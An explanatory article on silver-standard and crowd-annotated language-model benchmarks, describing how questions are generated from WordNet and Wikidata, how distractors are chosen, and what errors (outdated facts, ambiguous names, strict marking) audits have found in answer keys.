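# Silver-standard and crowd-annotated benchmarks for language models: noise, cost, size and control

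## What are silver-standard and crowd-annotated benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to score and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots. In a silver-standard benchmark, the answers come from an automatic procedure, often one that reads them out of a database of facts, and the makers accept that some of these unchecked answers will be wrong. In a crowd-annotated benchmark, many paid workers, most of them untrained, write the questions or label them with answers, usually through an online platform. Automatic generation is cheap and can produce hundreds of thousands of questions. Crowd work costs money for every question, but a person has at least read each one.

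Such a test is made up of items. Each item is a question with an answer key, which is the answer the test counts as correct, even if it is wrong. A multiple-choice item also has wrong options, called distractors. Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, generated multiple-choice items about word meanings to test models trained on school science questions. One item quotes the phrase "he had a sharp crease in his trousers" and asks what trousers are a type of. The key is "garment", and there are four distractors. A model's score is normally the share of items on which it picks the key.

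Researchers use that score to measure how good a model is and to rank models against each other. A flawed test can give inaccurate scores and still rank models well. Suppose that 5 in every 100 answer keys in a five-option test are wrong, at random. A model that knows every answer scores 95 instead of 100, and a model that would have scored 80 on a clean test scores about 76. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 19, but their order stays the same.

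Error of this sort, which favours no model and no answer, is random. Adding items will not raise the ceiling back to 100, but it does even out the share of points each model loses to bad keys. Systematic error is worse, because it pushes scores in one direction and does not shrink as the test grows. One common source is an artifact, a pattern left by the way items were made that lets a model guess the key without the intended knowledge. If the correct options tend to be longer than the distractors, a model can do well by picking the longest option, and adding ten thousand items made the same way would not reduce the inflation in its score.

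Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, argue that researchers should treat benchmarks as measuring instruments with a stated precision. AI researchers very often compare two systems on a crowd-made dataset without reporting whether it is precise enough to detect the difference between them, though nobody would use a metre stick to find out which of two sheets of paper is thicker. They also argue that datasets tend to become benchmarks by being the first or largest of their kind, and that researchers seldom ask afterwards how reliable those datasets are.

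### Gold and silver

A gold standard is test data whose answers people have checked and everyone then treats as correct. The term "silver standard" comes from corpus building, which means collecting texts and marking things in them, such as every mention of a gene. *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard* (Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues, 2010) describes how experts building a gold corpus go through many rounds of training on written guidelines. The resulting corpus is trustworthy, but small, expensive and slow to build.

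CALBC, a project of four European research groups, tried to annotate text without experts. Rebholz-Schuhman, van Mulligen and colleagues (2010), in *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, annotated 150,000 biomedical abstracts with the groups' taggers, which are programs that find names in text and sort them into types such as diseases or species. They kept an annotation if at least two of the four taggers marked the same stretch of text in the same way. They called the result a silver standard corpus and meant it to approximate a gold standard. The term was new. Hahn and colleagues wrote in July 2010 that the idea had only just appeared and that its validity was still an open experimental question, and Chowdhury and Lavelli (2011), in *Assessing the practical usability of an automatically annotated corpus*, still called it "a very recent direction".

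Requiring more taggers to agree can make the marks in such a corpus more accurate but less complete, so its makers have to decide how to balance the two. Hahn and colleagues had a biologist mark genes and proteins in 3,236 abstracts and compared the combined output of five taggers with the biologist's work. When they accepted anything that any one tagger had marked, 85% of the marks overlapped a real mention, and the marks covered 68% of the real mentions. When they required four of the five to agree, 99% of the marks were right, but they covered only 17% of the real mentions.

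The CALBC partners soon used their silver corpus as an answer key too. *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* reports a competition in which they and 12 outside participants scored their named entity recognition (NER) taggers against it. They said they used it because gold corpora are expensive and hold a few thousand documents at most. In an early study, Chowdhury and Lavelli tested the assumption that a large silver corpus helps despite its wrong and missing annotations, and found that the assumption was not fully correct.

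### The crowd

Paying a crowd to do experts' labelling work became common after Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tried it in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for pay. They chose five labelling tasks that already had expert answers and collected ten answers to each item from different accounts. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

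In one task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than another expert did. On average, the pooled ratings of four workers matched one expert, though two workers were enough for anger and ten were too few for fear. In another task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote of ten workers agreed with the expert key on 89.7% of a sample of pairs, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of different parts of the same collection.

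In the easiest task, workers decided what kind of president a passage was about. Their vote differed from the expert key on only one of 177 passages. In that passage, the key wrongly listed the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against it.

Welty and colleagues credit this work with letting the crowd do a job that had previously required linguists. They also think many early adopters drew a dangerous lesson from it, that a crowd should be judged by its agreement with experts. Judging a crowd this way means assuming that the experts made no mistakes, which the linguists had never really claimed.

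The experiment was also narrow in scope, despite its influence. Snow and colleagues asked workers only to choose between fixed options or give a number within a range. The workers labelled existing texts and did not have to invent questions or believable wrong answers. Workers on later benchmarks did, and the 2008 results are weak evidence about how well that goes.

### Knowledge graphs and triples

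Answers that do not come from a crowd often come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between concepts or things. Each link is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. WordNet, a database of about 117,000 English word meanings, covers general concepts and contains triples such as (trousers, is a type of, garment). Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is strong on particular people, places and works, and contains triples such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw).

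A program turns a triple into a question by filling in a template, which is a sentence with slots, such as "In which city was [subject] born?" Each link the question depends on counts as one hop. A question whose answer is that trousers are a type of clothing is a two-hop question, with one hop from trousers to garment and another from garment to clothing. All the items a program generates about one concept, such as trousers, make up a semantic cluster.

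People are still part of this process, but their work came earlier, when they entered the facts for some other purpose. Richardson and Sabharwal call WordNet an expert knowledge source and rely on it for that reason. Welty and colleagues are more wary. They list WordNet and Wikidata among collections that people gathered without a test in mind, and they warn that such collections bring their own ambiguity and bias when researchers turn them into tests.

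### Who writes the question and who decides the answer

"Crowd-annotated" can mean that workers write the questions or that they only label them, and "automatic" is just as vague. It helps to ask separately who writes the questions and who decides the answers.

Richardson and Sabharwal generated the questions in their WordNet tests from templates and took the correct answers from the WordNet graph. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that Talmor and colleagues published in 2019, also starts from a graph, ConceptNet, but uses it only to select a group of related concepts. A crowd worker then writes a question that one of these concepts answers and the others do not. The correct answer therefore depends on the worker's judgement, though the worker can choose only from the concepts selected from the graph.

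Crowd workers wrote almost everything in *Cosmos QA* (2019). Mechanical Turk workers read a paragraph from a personal blog and wrote up to two questions that take common sense to answer. For each question, the same worker also wrote up to two correct answers and three incorrect ones.

A newer method is to give a language model a document and have it write both a question and an answer. Unless a person or a second program checks the result, the accuracy of the answer key depends on how well the model read the document. *ScienceBenchmark* (Zhang, Deriu and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether a system can translate a plain-English question into a database query, had the model write only the questions. A program first built queries from templates, the language model GPT-3 then worded a question for each, and another model picked the best wordings. The query serves as the answer key and existed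 before GPT-3 wrote anything, so the main risk is a question that does not quite match it. *ScienceBenchmark* still used these items only for training. Experts wrote and reviewed the 100 test items for each of the three databases.

| How the items are made | Who writes the question | Who decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic, from a graph (Richardson and Sabharwal) | A template | The graph |
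| Graph picks the concepts, crowd writes (CommonsenseQA) | A crowd worker | The worker, among concepts from the graph |
| Crowd writes and labels (*Cosmos QA*) | A crowd worker | The same worker |
| Language model writes from documents | The model | The model, unless somebody checks |

Whether a test is silver or gold depends only on whether people have confirmed its answer key. Even a question generated from a template becomes a gold-standard item once people have confirmed its answer, and Richardson and Sabharwal turned some of their own items into gold-standard ones this way.

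Not everyone uses "gold" and "silver" this way. *Towards a Danish Semantic Reasoning Benchmark* (Pedersen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2024) compiles 3,800 test items from a Danish wordnet, a thesaurus and other resources that lexicographers had built over decades. The method is close to Richardson and Sabharwal's, but Pedersen and colleagues call these resources their "gold standard". They have a point, since lexicographers wrote the Danish entries, while the labels in the silver CALBC corpus were guesses made by programs. But a sound entry can still produce a bad question, for example when a template picks up a rare sense of a word. Pedersen and colleagues had this problem themselves, and for one task they chose the best examples by hand. It seems more useful to call the source gold and the unchecked items made from it silver.

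### The case for automatic generation

Richardson and Sabharwal defend their method against crowd annotation in a single sentence, which contains four separate claims.

1. The noise is small. Automatic generation, they write, "potentially introduces a little noise". The phrase carries no number. To get one, somebody has to draw an audit sample, a random subset of items that people check in order to estimate the error rate of the whole. Even a low rate would settle only part of the matter, because a few systematic errors can do more harm than many random ones.

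2. Annotation costs almost nothing. The "almost" matters, since Richardson and Sabharwal did hire a crowd. Five workers answered each question in a random sample of 500, to show how well people do on the test. For the questions about types of things, they also had workers answer a larger sample and threw out what the workers got wrong, which left gold-standard sets of about 2,000 questions. What they avoided was paying for every item.

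3. The tests can be much larger. Their WordNet sets hold about 86,000 distinct pairs of question and answer, and about 310,000 questions if one counts the versions with different distractors. The five science collections on which they trained their models had 34,596 training questions between them. The larger figure flatters the method somewhat, though. An average semantic cluster holds between 5 and 11 questions, depending on the set, and a model that has never learned what trousers are will probably miss several of them at once. Those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

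4. The makers control what each question tests. A program that builds an item from triples has a record of the relation, the number of hops and how close each distractor lies to the key, and it can change one of these while the rest stay fixed. The makers of *Cosmos QA* could only encourage their workers to write about causes, effects, facts or counterfactuals, and they left them free to write about something else. But a generator can ask only about what its graph records. The links that Richardson and Sabharwal used cover definitions, synonyms and types of things, and no combination of them yields a question about why a guest left a party early.

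## How is a question generated from a knowledge graph?

To generate questions from WordNet, a program needs a list of facts, templates to put them in, and a rule for finding wrong answers. Richardson and Sabharwal developed a procedure for all three, and later benchmarks adapt it to facts about people, places and works. Their item about trousers shows the whole procedure.

### The facts behind one item

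Richardson and Sabharwal treat WordNet as a graph with four kinds of node: concepts, words, definitions and example sentences. A concept is a single meaning, so "trouser" and "pant" belong to the same concept. Every link has a label and goes from a concept to a word for it, its definition, a sentence that uses one of those words, or a broader or narrower concept.

The question about trousers needs five triples:

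- (trousers, is a type of, garment)
- (trousers, has the example sentence, "he had a sharp crease in his trousers")
- (trousers, has the word, "trousers")
- (garment, has the word, "garment")
- (garment, has the definition, "an article of clothing")

The labels make automatic generation possible. A link labelled "has the definition" always ends in a definition, so the program can insert that text into the right slot of a sentence without interpreting it.

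### Turning triples into a question and a key

Richardson and Sabharwal's function GEN takes a set of triples and a template and returns a question with its answer key. For questions about broader types, the template contains the example sentence, followed by a question about what the word "is best described as a type of". GEN fills in the sentence and the word from the triples about trousers. It builds the answer key from the triples about garments, which gives "garment, defined as an article of clothing". Every option includes its definition so that the reader knows which meaning to consider.

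Other templates cover three more relations. One definition question quotes "The baby nestled her head" and asks for the best definition of "nestled"; the correct answer is "position comfortably". One question about narrower types quotes "they awaited her arrival" and asks for a specific type of arrival; the correct answer is a crash landing. Synonym questions give a definition, such as that of a grammatical category governing agreement between nouns and pronouns, and ask which words fit it (here, "gender"). Richardson and Sabharwal modelled the wording on questions in their science benchmarks.

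### Following more than one link

To get questions with more than one hop, the program collects everything it can reach from a concept by following "is a type of" links in one direction. Richardson and Sabharwal call this set HOPS and define it recursively. For the upward direction, in simplified notation:

HOPS(*c*) = the parents of *c*, together with HOPS(*p*) for each parent *p*

The program finds a concept's parents, which are the concepts one link up, then the parents of those, and continues until it runs out of links or reaches a limit. Richardson and Sabharwal set the limit at five hops because most WordNet concepts have no more than that.

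From trousers, the links lead to garment, then clothing, then consumer goods, then commodity. Trousers are a type of each of these, so each can be the key of a different question. The question with the key "commodity" takes four hops. For questions about narrower types, the program runs the same search downwards.

### Finding four wrong answers

A second function, DISTR, finds the distractors, or wrong answers. Most random concepts would be too easy to rule out (few people would hesitate between "garment" and "parliament"), so DISTR looks for concepts close to the one in the question.

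The program looks for distractors in two places, the first of which is the opposite direction from the key. If the key is broader than the concept, the program takes distractors from the narrower terms, and vice versa. This works because "is a type of" runs only one way. Breeches are a type of trousers, for example, so "trousers" is a wrong answer to a question that asks for a type of breeches.

The second place is what Richardson and Sabharwal call the sister family. A concept's sisters are the other children of its parent. The sister family of depth 1 contains only the sisters, and at greater depths it includes their descendants too:

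SISTER(*c*, *d*) = all sisters of *c*, together with everything up to *d* − 1 levels below them

Richardson and Sabharwal illustrate the rule with the verb in "The toddler could count". The correct answer is "recite", because WordNet classes this sort of counting as a kind of reciting. The distractors include "count-down", which is below "count" in WordNet, and "spell", a sister of "count" because spelling a word aloud is also a kind of reciting. They also include "misspell", which is one level below "spell".

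They do not print the distractors for the trousers item, but the rule shows what they could be. HyperDic's *trousers*, an online display of the WordNet entry, lists bell-bottoms and breeches as narrower terms. Skirts are another type of garment, and kilts are a type of skirt. A complete item could therefore offer these five options, each followed by its definition:

| Option | Position in WordNet | Role |
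|---|---|---|
| Garment | One link above trousers | Key |
| Bell-bottoms | One link below trousers | Distractor |
| Breeches | One link below trousers | Distractor |
| Skirt | Sister of trousers | Distractor |
| Kilt | One link below a sister | Distractor |

For definition and synonym questions, the program can take distractors from above or below in the graph, or from the sister family. It also produces versions with random distractors for comparison. The same question and key can therefore appear several times with different wrong answers, some much closer to the key than others.

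This procedure doesn't require WordNet. Pedersen and colleagues graded their distractors by the distance between words in a Danish thesaurus, instead of the number of links between them in WordNet. In one item, the target is *havluft* (ocean air), and the key is its neighbour *søluft* (sea air). The closest distractor, *stratussky* (stratus cloud), comes from another subgroup under the same keyword. *Øhav* (archipelago) comes from another section of the same chapter, and *kontamination* (contamination) from a different chapter.

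### Why the question includes a sentence

A triple links concepts, but a question has to express them in words, and most common words have several meanings. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore include a sentence that shows which meaning is intended. To ask about "bank" as a financial institution, they include "he cashed a check at the bank", which rules out the side of a river. Such a sentence can also help with a word that is rare in a model's training data.

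Even "trouser" has two meanings in WordNet. Visual Thesaurus lists the ordinary garment and a garment or part of one "designed for or relating to trousers". One example sentence for the second sense is about a man who ripped his left trouser on a fence. The example for the first sense mentions a sharp crease, which does little to separate the two, but most readers would assume the first sense anyway.

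Without a sentence to show which sense of a word is meant, a generated question can rely on a rare one. One of Pedersen and colleagues' templates states that one thing is another. It produced the statement that a chicken is a drinkable liquid, with the answer "true", because *kylling*, the Danish for chicken, can also mean a small bottle of brandy. The same template produced "a river is a feeling", because *flod* has a figurative sense of emotional chaos.

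A main reason Richardson and Sabharwal chose WordNet over ConceptNet was its example sentences. But only about 33,000 of WordNet's 117,000 concepts have one, so any template that needs an example sentence leaves out more than two thirds of them.

### What came out

The procedure produced four WordNet datasets, which Richardson and Sabharwal call WordNetQA collectively. The first column of figures counts each pair of question and key once. The second counts each version of a pair separately if its distractors differ.

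| Subject of the questions | Distinct questions | With varied distractors | Concepts covered | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader types | 19,705 | 35,094 | 7,849 | 5 |
| Narrower types | 6,697 | 35,243 | 3,452 | 11 |
| Synonyms | 28,254 | 91,069 | 15,632 | 6 |
| Definitions | 31,380 | 148,662 | 15,159 | 10 |

Most of the size comes from varying the distractors. The average definition question appears in nearly five versions, which turns 31,380 questions into 148,662. The cluster for trousers, which is typical of the broader types, has six questions spread over four keys. Three of the six have the key "consumer goods" and differ only in their wrong answers.

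The totals also depend on settings the makers choose. The first version of the paper reported 66,800 questions about narrower types, and the published version has little more than half as many from the same 3,452 concepts.

Richardson and Sabharwal used at most 3,000 questions from each dataset for training and kept the rest for development and testing, whereas most items usually go to training. They wanted to find out what models already knew, and large held-out sets let them break scores down by number of hops and type of distractor.

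### A dictionary instead of a graph

The fifth dataset, DictionaryQA, comes from the GNU Collaborative International Dictionary of English, a free dictionary based largely on the 1913 Webster's. The dictionary has about 155,000 entries, 33,000 of them with an example sentence. It does not link broader and narrower concepts or group synonyms, so it has no hops to follow or sisters to use as distractors. Richardson and Sabharwal treated each entry as a separate meaning and reused the template for definition questions.

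DictionaryQA differs from WordNetQA in its distractors, which are other definitions of the same word, with random definitions added where a word has too few. "Gift", for example, has separate entries for a present, a bribe and a talent, and the entry for talent includes the phrase "the gift of wit". A model that knows roughly what a word means may be able to dismiss the wrong answers in WordNetQA, but in DictionaryQA several options can be valid definitions of the word, so the model must use the sentence to tell which one is right.

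The first version of this dataset had 9,000 questions, split equally between training, development and testing. Each question is its own cluster. Richardson and Sabharwal later stopped taking distractors from entries without example sentences, because those definitions helped models guess the correct answer. For "gift", this excludes both the "present" and "bribe" senses as distractors.

### Facts about the world

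Benchmarks of factual knowledge usually start from Wikidata, which had roughly 118 million entries in August 2025. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a downloaded copy of Wikidata to build FACT-BENCH, a set of 20,000 questions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) queries Wikidata afresh each time it generates a test. Its name refers to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in fluent prose.

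In both FACT-BENCH and KGHaluBench, the model being tested writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The questions therefore need no distractors, but the benchmarks need a way to recognise a correct answer in the model's own words. A language model phrases the questions in FACT-BENCH, and several mark the answers in KGHaluBench, but in both the correct answer still comes from the graph.

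### Choosing the facts

Many true triples make poor questions because they have more than one correct answer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Örjan Sandred, a composer whom Wikidata lists as a student of Sven-David Sandström. A composer may have had several teachers, so a model could name a different one and be right. The relation "doctoral advisor" is safer. Yuan and colleagues checked Wikidata's relations by hand and kept 134 that were very likely to have a single answer, of which 90 have text answers, 22 have dates and 22 have numbers.

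They then removed triples that shared both a subject and a relation, since these would give one question two answers. They also removed subjects whose Wikipedia titles contain brackets, which Wikipedia uses to tell namesakes apart. Finally, they required the subject to have a Wikipedia article that mentions the answer, because they assumed that every language model had trained on Wikipedia and thought it unfair to ask about facts that a model could never have encountered.

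From what remained, they drew 1,000 triples in each of 20 fields, such as finance, travel and literature. Half of the subjects in each field came from the most-viewed quarter of Wikipedia articles and half from the least-viewed quarter. Without such a rule, the balance between famous and obscure subjects would depend on what Wikidata contains.

Robertson and colleagues start from a subject instead of a relation. Their program takes a random sample of Wikidata entries and keeps those of certain types, such as people, businesses and paintings. It gives priority to the less common types, because entries about people would otherwise dominate the sample. It then picks one entry and collects the facts linked directly to it. A filter removes relations that would make bad questions, including images, given names and official websites. The program picks three of the remaining facts at random, or moves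 on to the next entry if there are fewer than three.

This filter is looser than the one for FACT-BENCH. Occupation and children both pass it, although many people have several of each.

### Wording the question

KGHaluBench uses one template for every question. It asks for an overview of the subject in around 200 words and lists three details the answer must include. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, these are his occupation, place of birth and children.

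The template also gives Robin Williams's birth and death years, 1951–2014, after his name. For living people it gives the year of birth, and for anything other than a person it gives the type of thing. These additions serve the same purpose as WordNet's example sentences, since they show which Robin Williams is meant without giving away any of the facts in the test.

Yuan and colleagues thought templates made questions too uniform, and they also wanted more specific wording, so they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a question from each triple. For example, Wikidata gives the birthplace of the comics writer Dan Wickline as "Norwalk, California". If asked only where he was born, a model could correctly answer "Norwalk" or "California", and neither would match the key. A question that asks for the city and state has only one good answer. Yuan and colleagues tried several sets of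 instructions for Claude and kept the one that worked best.

Such a question therefore needs a relation with one answer and wording that shows how precise that answer should be.

### Recognising a correct answer

A person or place often has several names, so Yuan and colleagues accepted any of the alternative names that Wikidata lists for each answer. They converted dates to a single format and checked numbers together with their units, so "500 km" and "500 kilometers" both count, but "500" alone does not.

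One reported score is strict and requires the model's whole reply to match an accepted answer. A more lenient score requires only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in the reply, which is useful for models that give the right answer inside a longer paragraph.

Matching words would not be enough for KGHaluBench, whose answers run to about 200 words. Robertson and colleagues mark them in stages:

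1. A small language model decides whether the reply is a real attempt. A model that declines to answer or admits that it does not know the subject gets one point out of three.
2. A program compares the reply with the subject's Wikipedia description, using a score based 70% on similarity of meaning and 30% on shared words. A reply that falls below a threshold is probably about something else and gets no points.
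3. A language model turns each of the three facts from Wikidata into a plain sentence.
4. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another looks for each fact in the reply. If it does not find the fact, a larger language model checks, and a third model settles any direct contradiction between them.

Each fact found earns one point. The last two stages agreed with human judges on 87.74% of facts, so the marking adds some error even where Wikidata is right.

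A further complication is that every run of KGHaluBench has new questions, and one model may get a harder set than another. Robertson and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a question as

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*Q* − *P*)))

where *Q* is the average complexity of the three relations, *P* is the popularity of the subject on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. Popularity combines figures such as page views and the number of links to other entries. To set the weights, they used the answers of 34 models to 1,500 questions each. They then multiply a model's accuracy by the difficulty of its questions and divide by the average difficulty across all runs.

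The adjustment only slightly reduced the typical spread between runs of the same model, from 2.57 percentage points to 2.45 across 25 models. Robertson and colleagues also averaged over ten runs of 150 questions, which probably does more to make the comparison fair.

### Testing whether answers fit together

A generator can also combine several triples to test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called ProbCT. Its facts come from Open English WordNet, a newer, volunteer-maintained version of WordNet, and from YAGO, a knowledge graph with facts about named people and places.

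A template turns each triple into a short statement, such as "A golden retriever is a dog". The program then joins two or three statements with a logical rule, which depends on how the types are linked in the graph. If one type lies above another, anything that belongs to the lower type also belongs to the higher one. If two types are sisters, nothing can belong to both. WordNetQA uses sister types as distractors, and ProbCT uses them to create contradictions.

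| Rule | Example | Satisfied by chance | Items kept from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 75% | 1,049 |
| Chain of two links | A golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so it is a mammal | 87.5% | 1,091 |
| Negation | A golden retriever either is or is not a dog | 50% | 956 |
| Exclusive types | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, but not both | 50% | 1,468 |
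| Exclusive places | Paris is in France or Germany, but not both | 50% | 915 |

To score a model, Richardson and colleagues measure how likely it is to continue "A golden retriever is a" with "dog" and with "mammal". They rescale these probabilities, since many other words could also sensibly come next, and use them to calculate how likely it is that the rule "if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal" holds. The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false. If the rescaled probabilities are 0.7 for "dog" and 0.45 for "mammal", the rule fails with a probability of 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.39, and holds with a probability of about 0.61.

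That is worse than chance. If each statement had an even chance of being true, the implication would hold in three cases out of four. Richardson and colleagues count an item as passed only if the model does better than this baseline, so the model in the example fails.

ProbCT uses a language model as a filter. The program first generated 2,000 candidates for each rule. A small OpenAI model then kept an item only if its statements were grammatical, unambiguous, about well-known things and true. It kept 5,479 of the 10,000 candidates, about 55%. ProbCT discards items with ambiguous words like "bat", which can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, whereas WordNetQA adds a sentence to show which meaning applies.

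A last filter removed items in which the model splits the tested word into several tokens, the units in which language models read and write text, because the scoring method works only on single-token words. Models split words differently, so the final set of items depends on the model. For implication, 514 items remained for Google's Gemma 3 models, but only 369 for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

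## What goes wrong in automatically generated questions?

The filter for ProbCT rejected about 45% of the candidate items, some because they were obscure and others because they were ambiguous, ungrammatical or false. Without such a filter, these faults end up in the test. The faults can come from the facts in the source, the program's choice of answers or the wording of the question. Checking the keyed answer against an encyclopedia catches only some of them, because a question can be impossible to answer even when its keyed answer is true.

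### Wrong and outdated facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives an unusually detailed account of errors in questions from Wikidata. Li's test estimates a language model's size from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, 557 of them from Wikidata. Li checked the harder Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and other sources and found several kinds of errors in the answer key.

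Some answer keys were out of date. Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. Other keys were simply wrong, such as a founding year of 2015 for Makran Medical College, which Wikipedia dates to 2017.

In other cases, Wikidata's editors had used a field in a way that its label does not suggest. They had listed Susse Frères, the foundry that cast Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* in bronze, as its "creator". If a template uses that field to ask who made the sculpture, the answer key names the foundry, and a model that answers "Giacometti" is marked wrong.

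A program can also pick the wrong fact from a correct entry. Wikidata gives 1947 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, but Li's program stored 1905, apparently the date of the building. Some facts are also disputed. Wikidata assigns Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, to Vietnam, but China and the Philippines claim it too.

Li made 119 changes to the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers, which contain 341 such questions in the final version. (Li also gives the number audited as 557, but that is the total for all seven tiers.) Of the 119 changes, 64 added details to ambiguous questions, 51 replaced a question, partly for variety, and only four corrected an answer. In this test, false facts were a much smaller problem than unclear questions.

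### Which facts are reliable?

Before the audit, every Wikidata question in the two hardest tiers asked for a founding year. Li also wanted other kinds of facts, so a program collected candidates over ten rounds, and Li checked about 120 of them online.

| Kind of fact | Share that passed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | The program took the wrong date |
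| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
| Director of a film | 67–100% | Several films share a title |
| Founder of an organisation | 75% | The founder is another organisation |
| Sculptor | About 70% | The entry names the foundry |
| Painter | About 70% | Many paintings share a title |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The entry names the author of the story |
| Headquarters | 25% | The company has moved |

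The ranking makes sense, since companies move their headquarters far more often than rivers change location. The exact percentages are much less informative, because about 120 checks spread over this many kinds of fact leave roughly a dozen for each. If 3 out of 12 headquarters passed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. Even 12 passes out of 12 for rivers would be compatible with a true rate of 74%.

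The candidates were also a biased sample of obscure facts. Li gave each question to six models of increasing ability and put it in the hardest tier if all six got it wrong. A wrong answer key pushes questions into that tier, because it marks correct answers as wrong. Roku is not an obscure company, so the question about its headquarters was probably hard only because the key was out of date.

The results after correction support this explanation. Li reports that all five questions with corrected answers (the count is four elsewhere in the paper) fell from tier 7 to tier 5, because models that had been marked wrong were now marked right. Selecting questions that strong models get wrong therefore also selects for wrong answer keys. The pass rates in the table probably understate Wikidata's reliability on obscure subjects.

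A random sample gave a much better result for *FAME* (Zeng, Shan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 128,000 items for testing model editing. Model editing means changing what a language model has learned about particular facts without retraining it. Zeng, Shan and colleagues took their triples from Wikidata and from DBpedia, a graph extracted largely from Wikipedia. After filtering out ambiguous triples, they checked 100 at random and found 96 correct. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 90% and 99%.

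The two results do not contradict each other. Zeng and colleagues did not select facts that models had missed, and they checked only whether a triple was true. A true triple can still make a bad question. For example, Wikidata may name the right painter for one *Madonna and Child*, but dozens of paintings have that title. An error rate of a few percent in the source seems a reasonable guess for ordinary facts, and a much higher rate for facts that change often.

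### Right answers that count as wrong

A knowledge graph contains only what somebody has entered, so a model can give a correct answer that is missing from the key. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, found many examples when they audited question sets based on such graphs. One question asks which fossil specimen dates from the Eocene, which lasted about 20 million years, but the only accepted answer is *Darwinius masillae*, an early primate. Another asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred. The key is Lindsay Lohan, but almost any famous American actress would fit.

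A question can also have several correct answers at different levels of detail, such as "Norwalk" and "California" for Dan Wickline's birthplace. Yuan and colleagues took precautions against this in FACT-BENCH, but when they checked 2,000 of the finished questions by hand, they found that 201 (10%) were ambiguous or had no support in Wikipedia.

They replaced those 201 questions and used the corrected sample to compare models. They estimate that a perfect model would score about 90% on the full evaluation set of 15,000 questions. Their figure combines ambiguity with another fault, but it comes from a large sample of finished questions and is one of the best measurements available.

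Even with a complete and specific key, correct answers can be marked wrong if the marking is too strict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model answering "Australian dollar" when the key is "AUD". On their own question set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 47% when its answers had to match the key exactly, and 57% when a second model also accepted answers with the same meaning. Some of those ten points may come from the second model being too lenient, but strict marking can evidently lower a model's score as much as the bad questions in FACT-BENCH do.

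### Names and words with several meanings

The Danish template described a chicken as a drinkable liquid because it used a rare sense of a common word. Proper names cause the same problem on a larger scale. Li found that about 12% of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers contained an ambiguous name. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" could be about a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida.

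The remedy is to add a detail from another field in the same entry, such as the state or the year of a painting, but this also makes the question easier. About 30% of the candidates that Li treated this way moved from tier 7 to tier 5, and another 5% produced inconsistent results across the six models and had to be discarded.

Li later ran an automatic check for shared names on the complete test, which flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, or 6.4%. One had a known wrong answer, 29 were Wikidata questions, and the other 59 were about computer scientists who shared a name with another published researcher. Removing all 89 changed the estimated sizes of leading models by less than 5%.

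A program that generates questions can even put an entity in the wrong category. Sixteen of the people labeled as computer scientists in Li's hardest tier were from other fields, including a chemist and a virologist. Zhang and colleagues found a question asking whether Bristol or Jerusalem is at a lower elevation, in which the identifier attached to "Jerusalem" belongs to a musician.

### Distractors that are correct

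Multiple-choice questions can also have two correct options by mistake. The program has to assume that a distractor is wrong, usually because the graph contains no link that would make it right, but the graph may be incomplete. For example, a program might ask who taught the composer Örjan Sandred and offer as a distractor a real teacher of his who is missing from Wikidata. A model that chose this teacher would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

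Distractors from the sister family can also be correct answers, because concepts with the same parent can overlap. WordNet lists both "poet" and "dramatist" under "writer". If a question asked what kind of writer Shakespeare was, a program that relied only on the sister relation might use one as the correct answer and the other as a distractor, although he was both.

Richardson and Sabharwal wanted close distractors because they make a question harder, but these are also the distractors most likely to be defensible answers. The risk is especially high in DictionaryQA, where the distractors are other definitions of the same word, because a dictionary may separate senses that a single example sentence does not. Richardson and Sabharwal did not measure how many distractors were true. They acknowledge that some questions may be faulty and leave the problem for future work.

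### Questions that read oddly or ask something else

Templates force many different facts into the same sentence pattern, which some do not fit. One WordNetQA item quotes "The thief eluded the police" and asks what "eluded" is a type of. The correct answer is "escape event", defined as "to run away from". No person would write the question this way, but most readers can work out what it means.

Other questions ask for something other than what the program was meant to produce. One item in Zhang and colleagues' audit asks for the time zone in the place "where the time zone is Central Western". The question contains its own answer, but the answer key is a list of forms of government. Language models can make similar mistakes when they write questions without a template. One model-written question asks which American university alumnus has the same nationality as the creator of *Kryptos*. The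 sculptor is American, so any American graduate qualifies.

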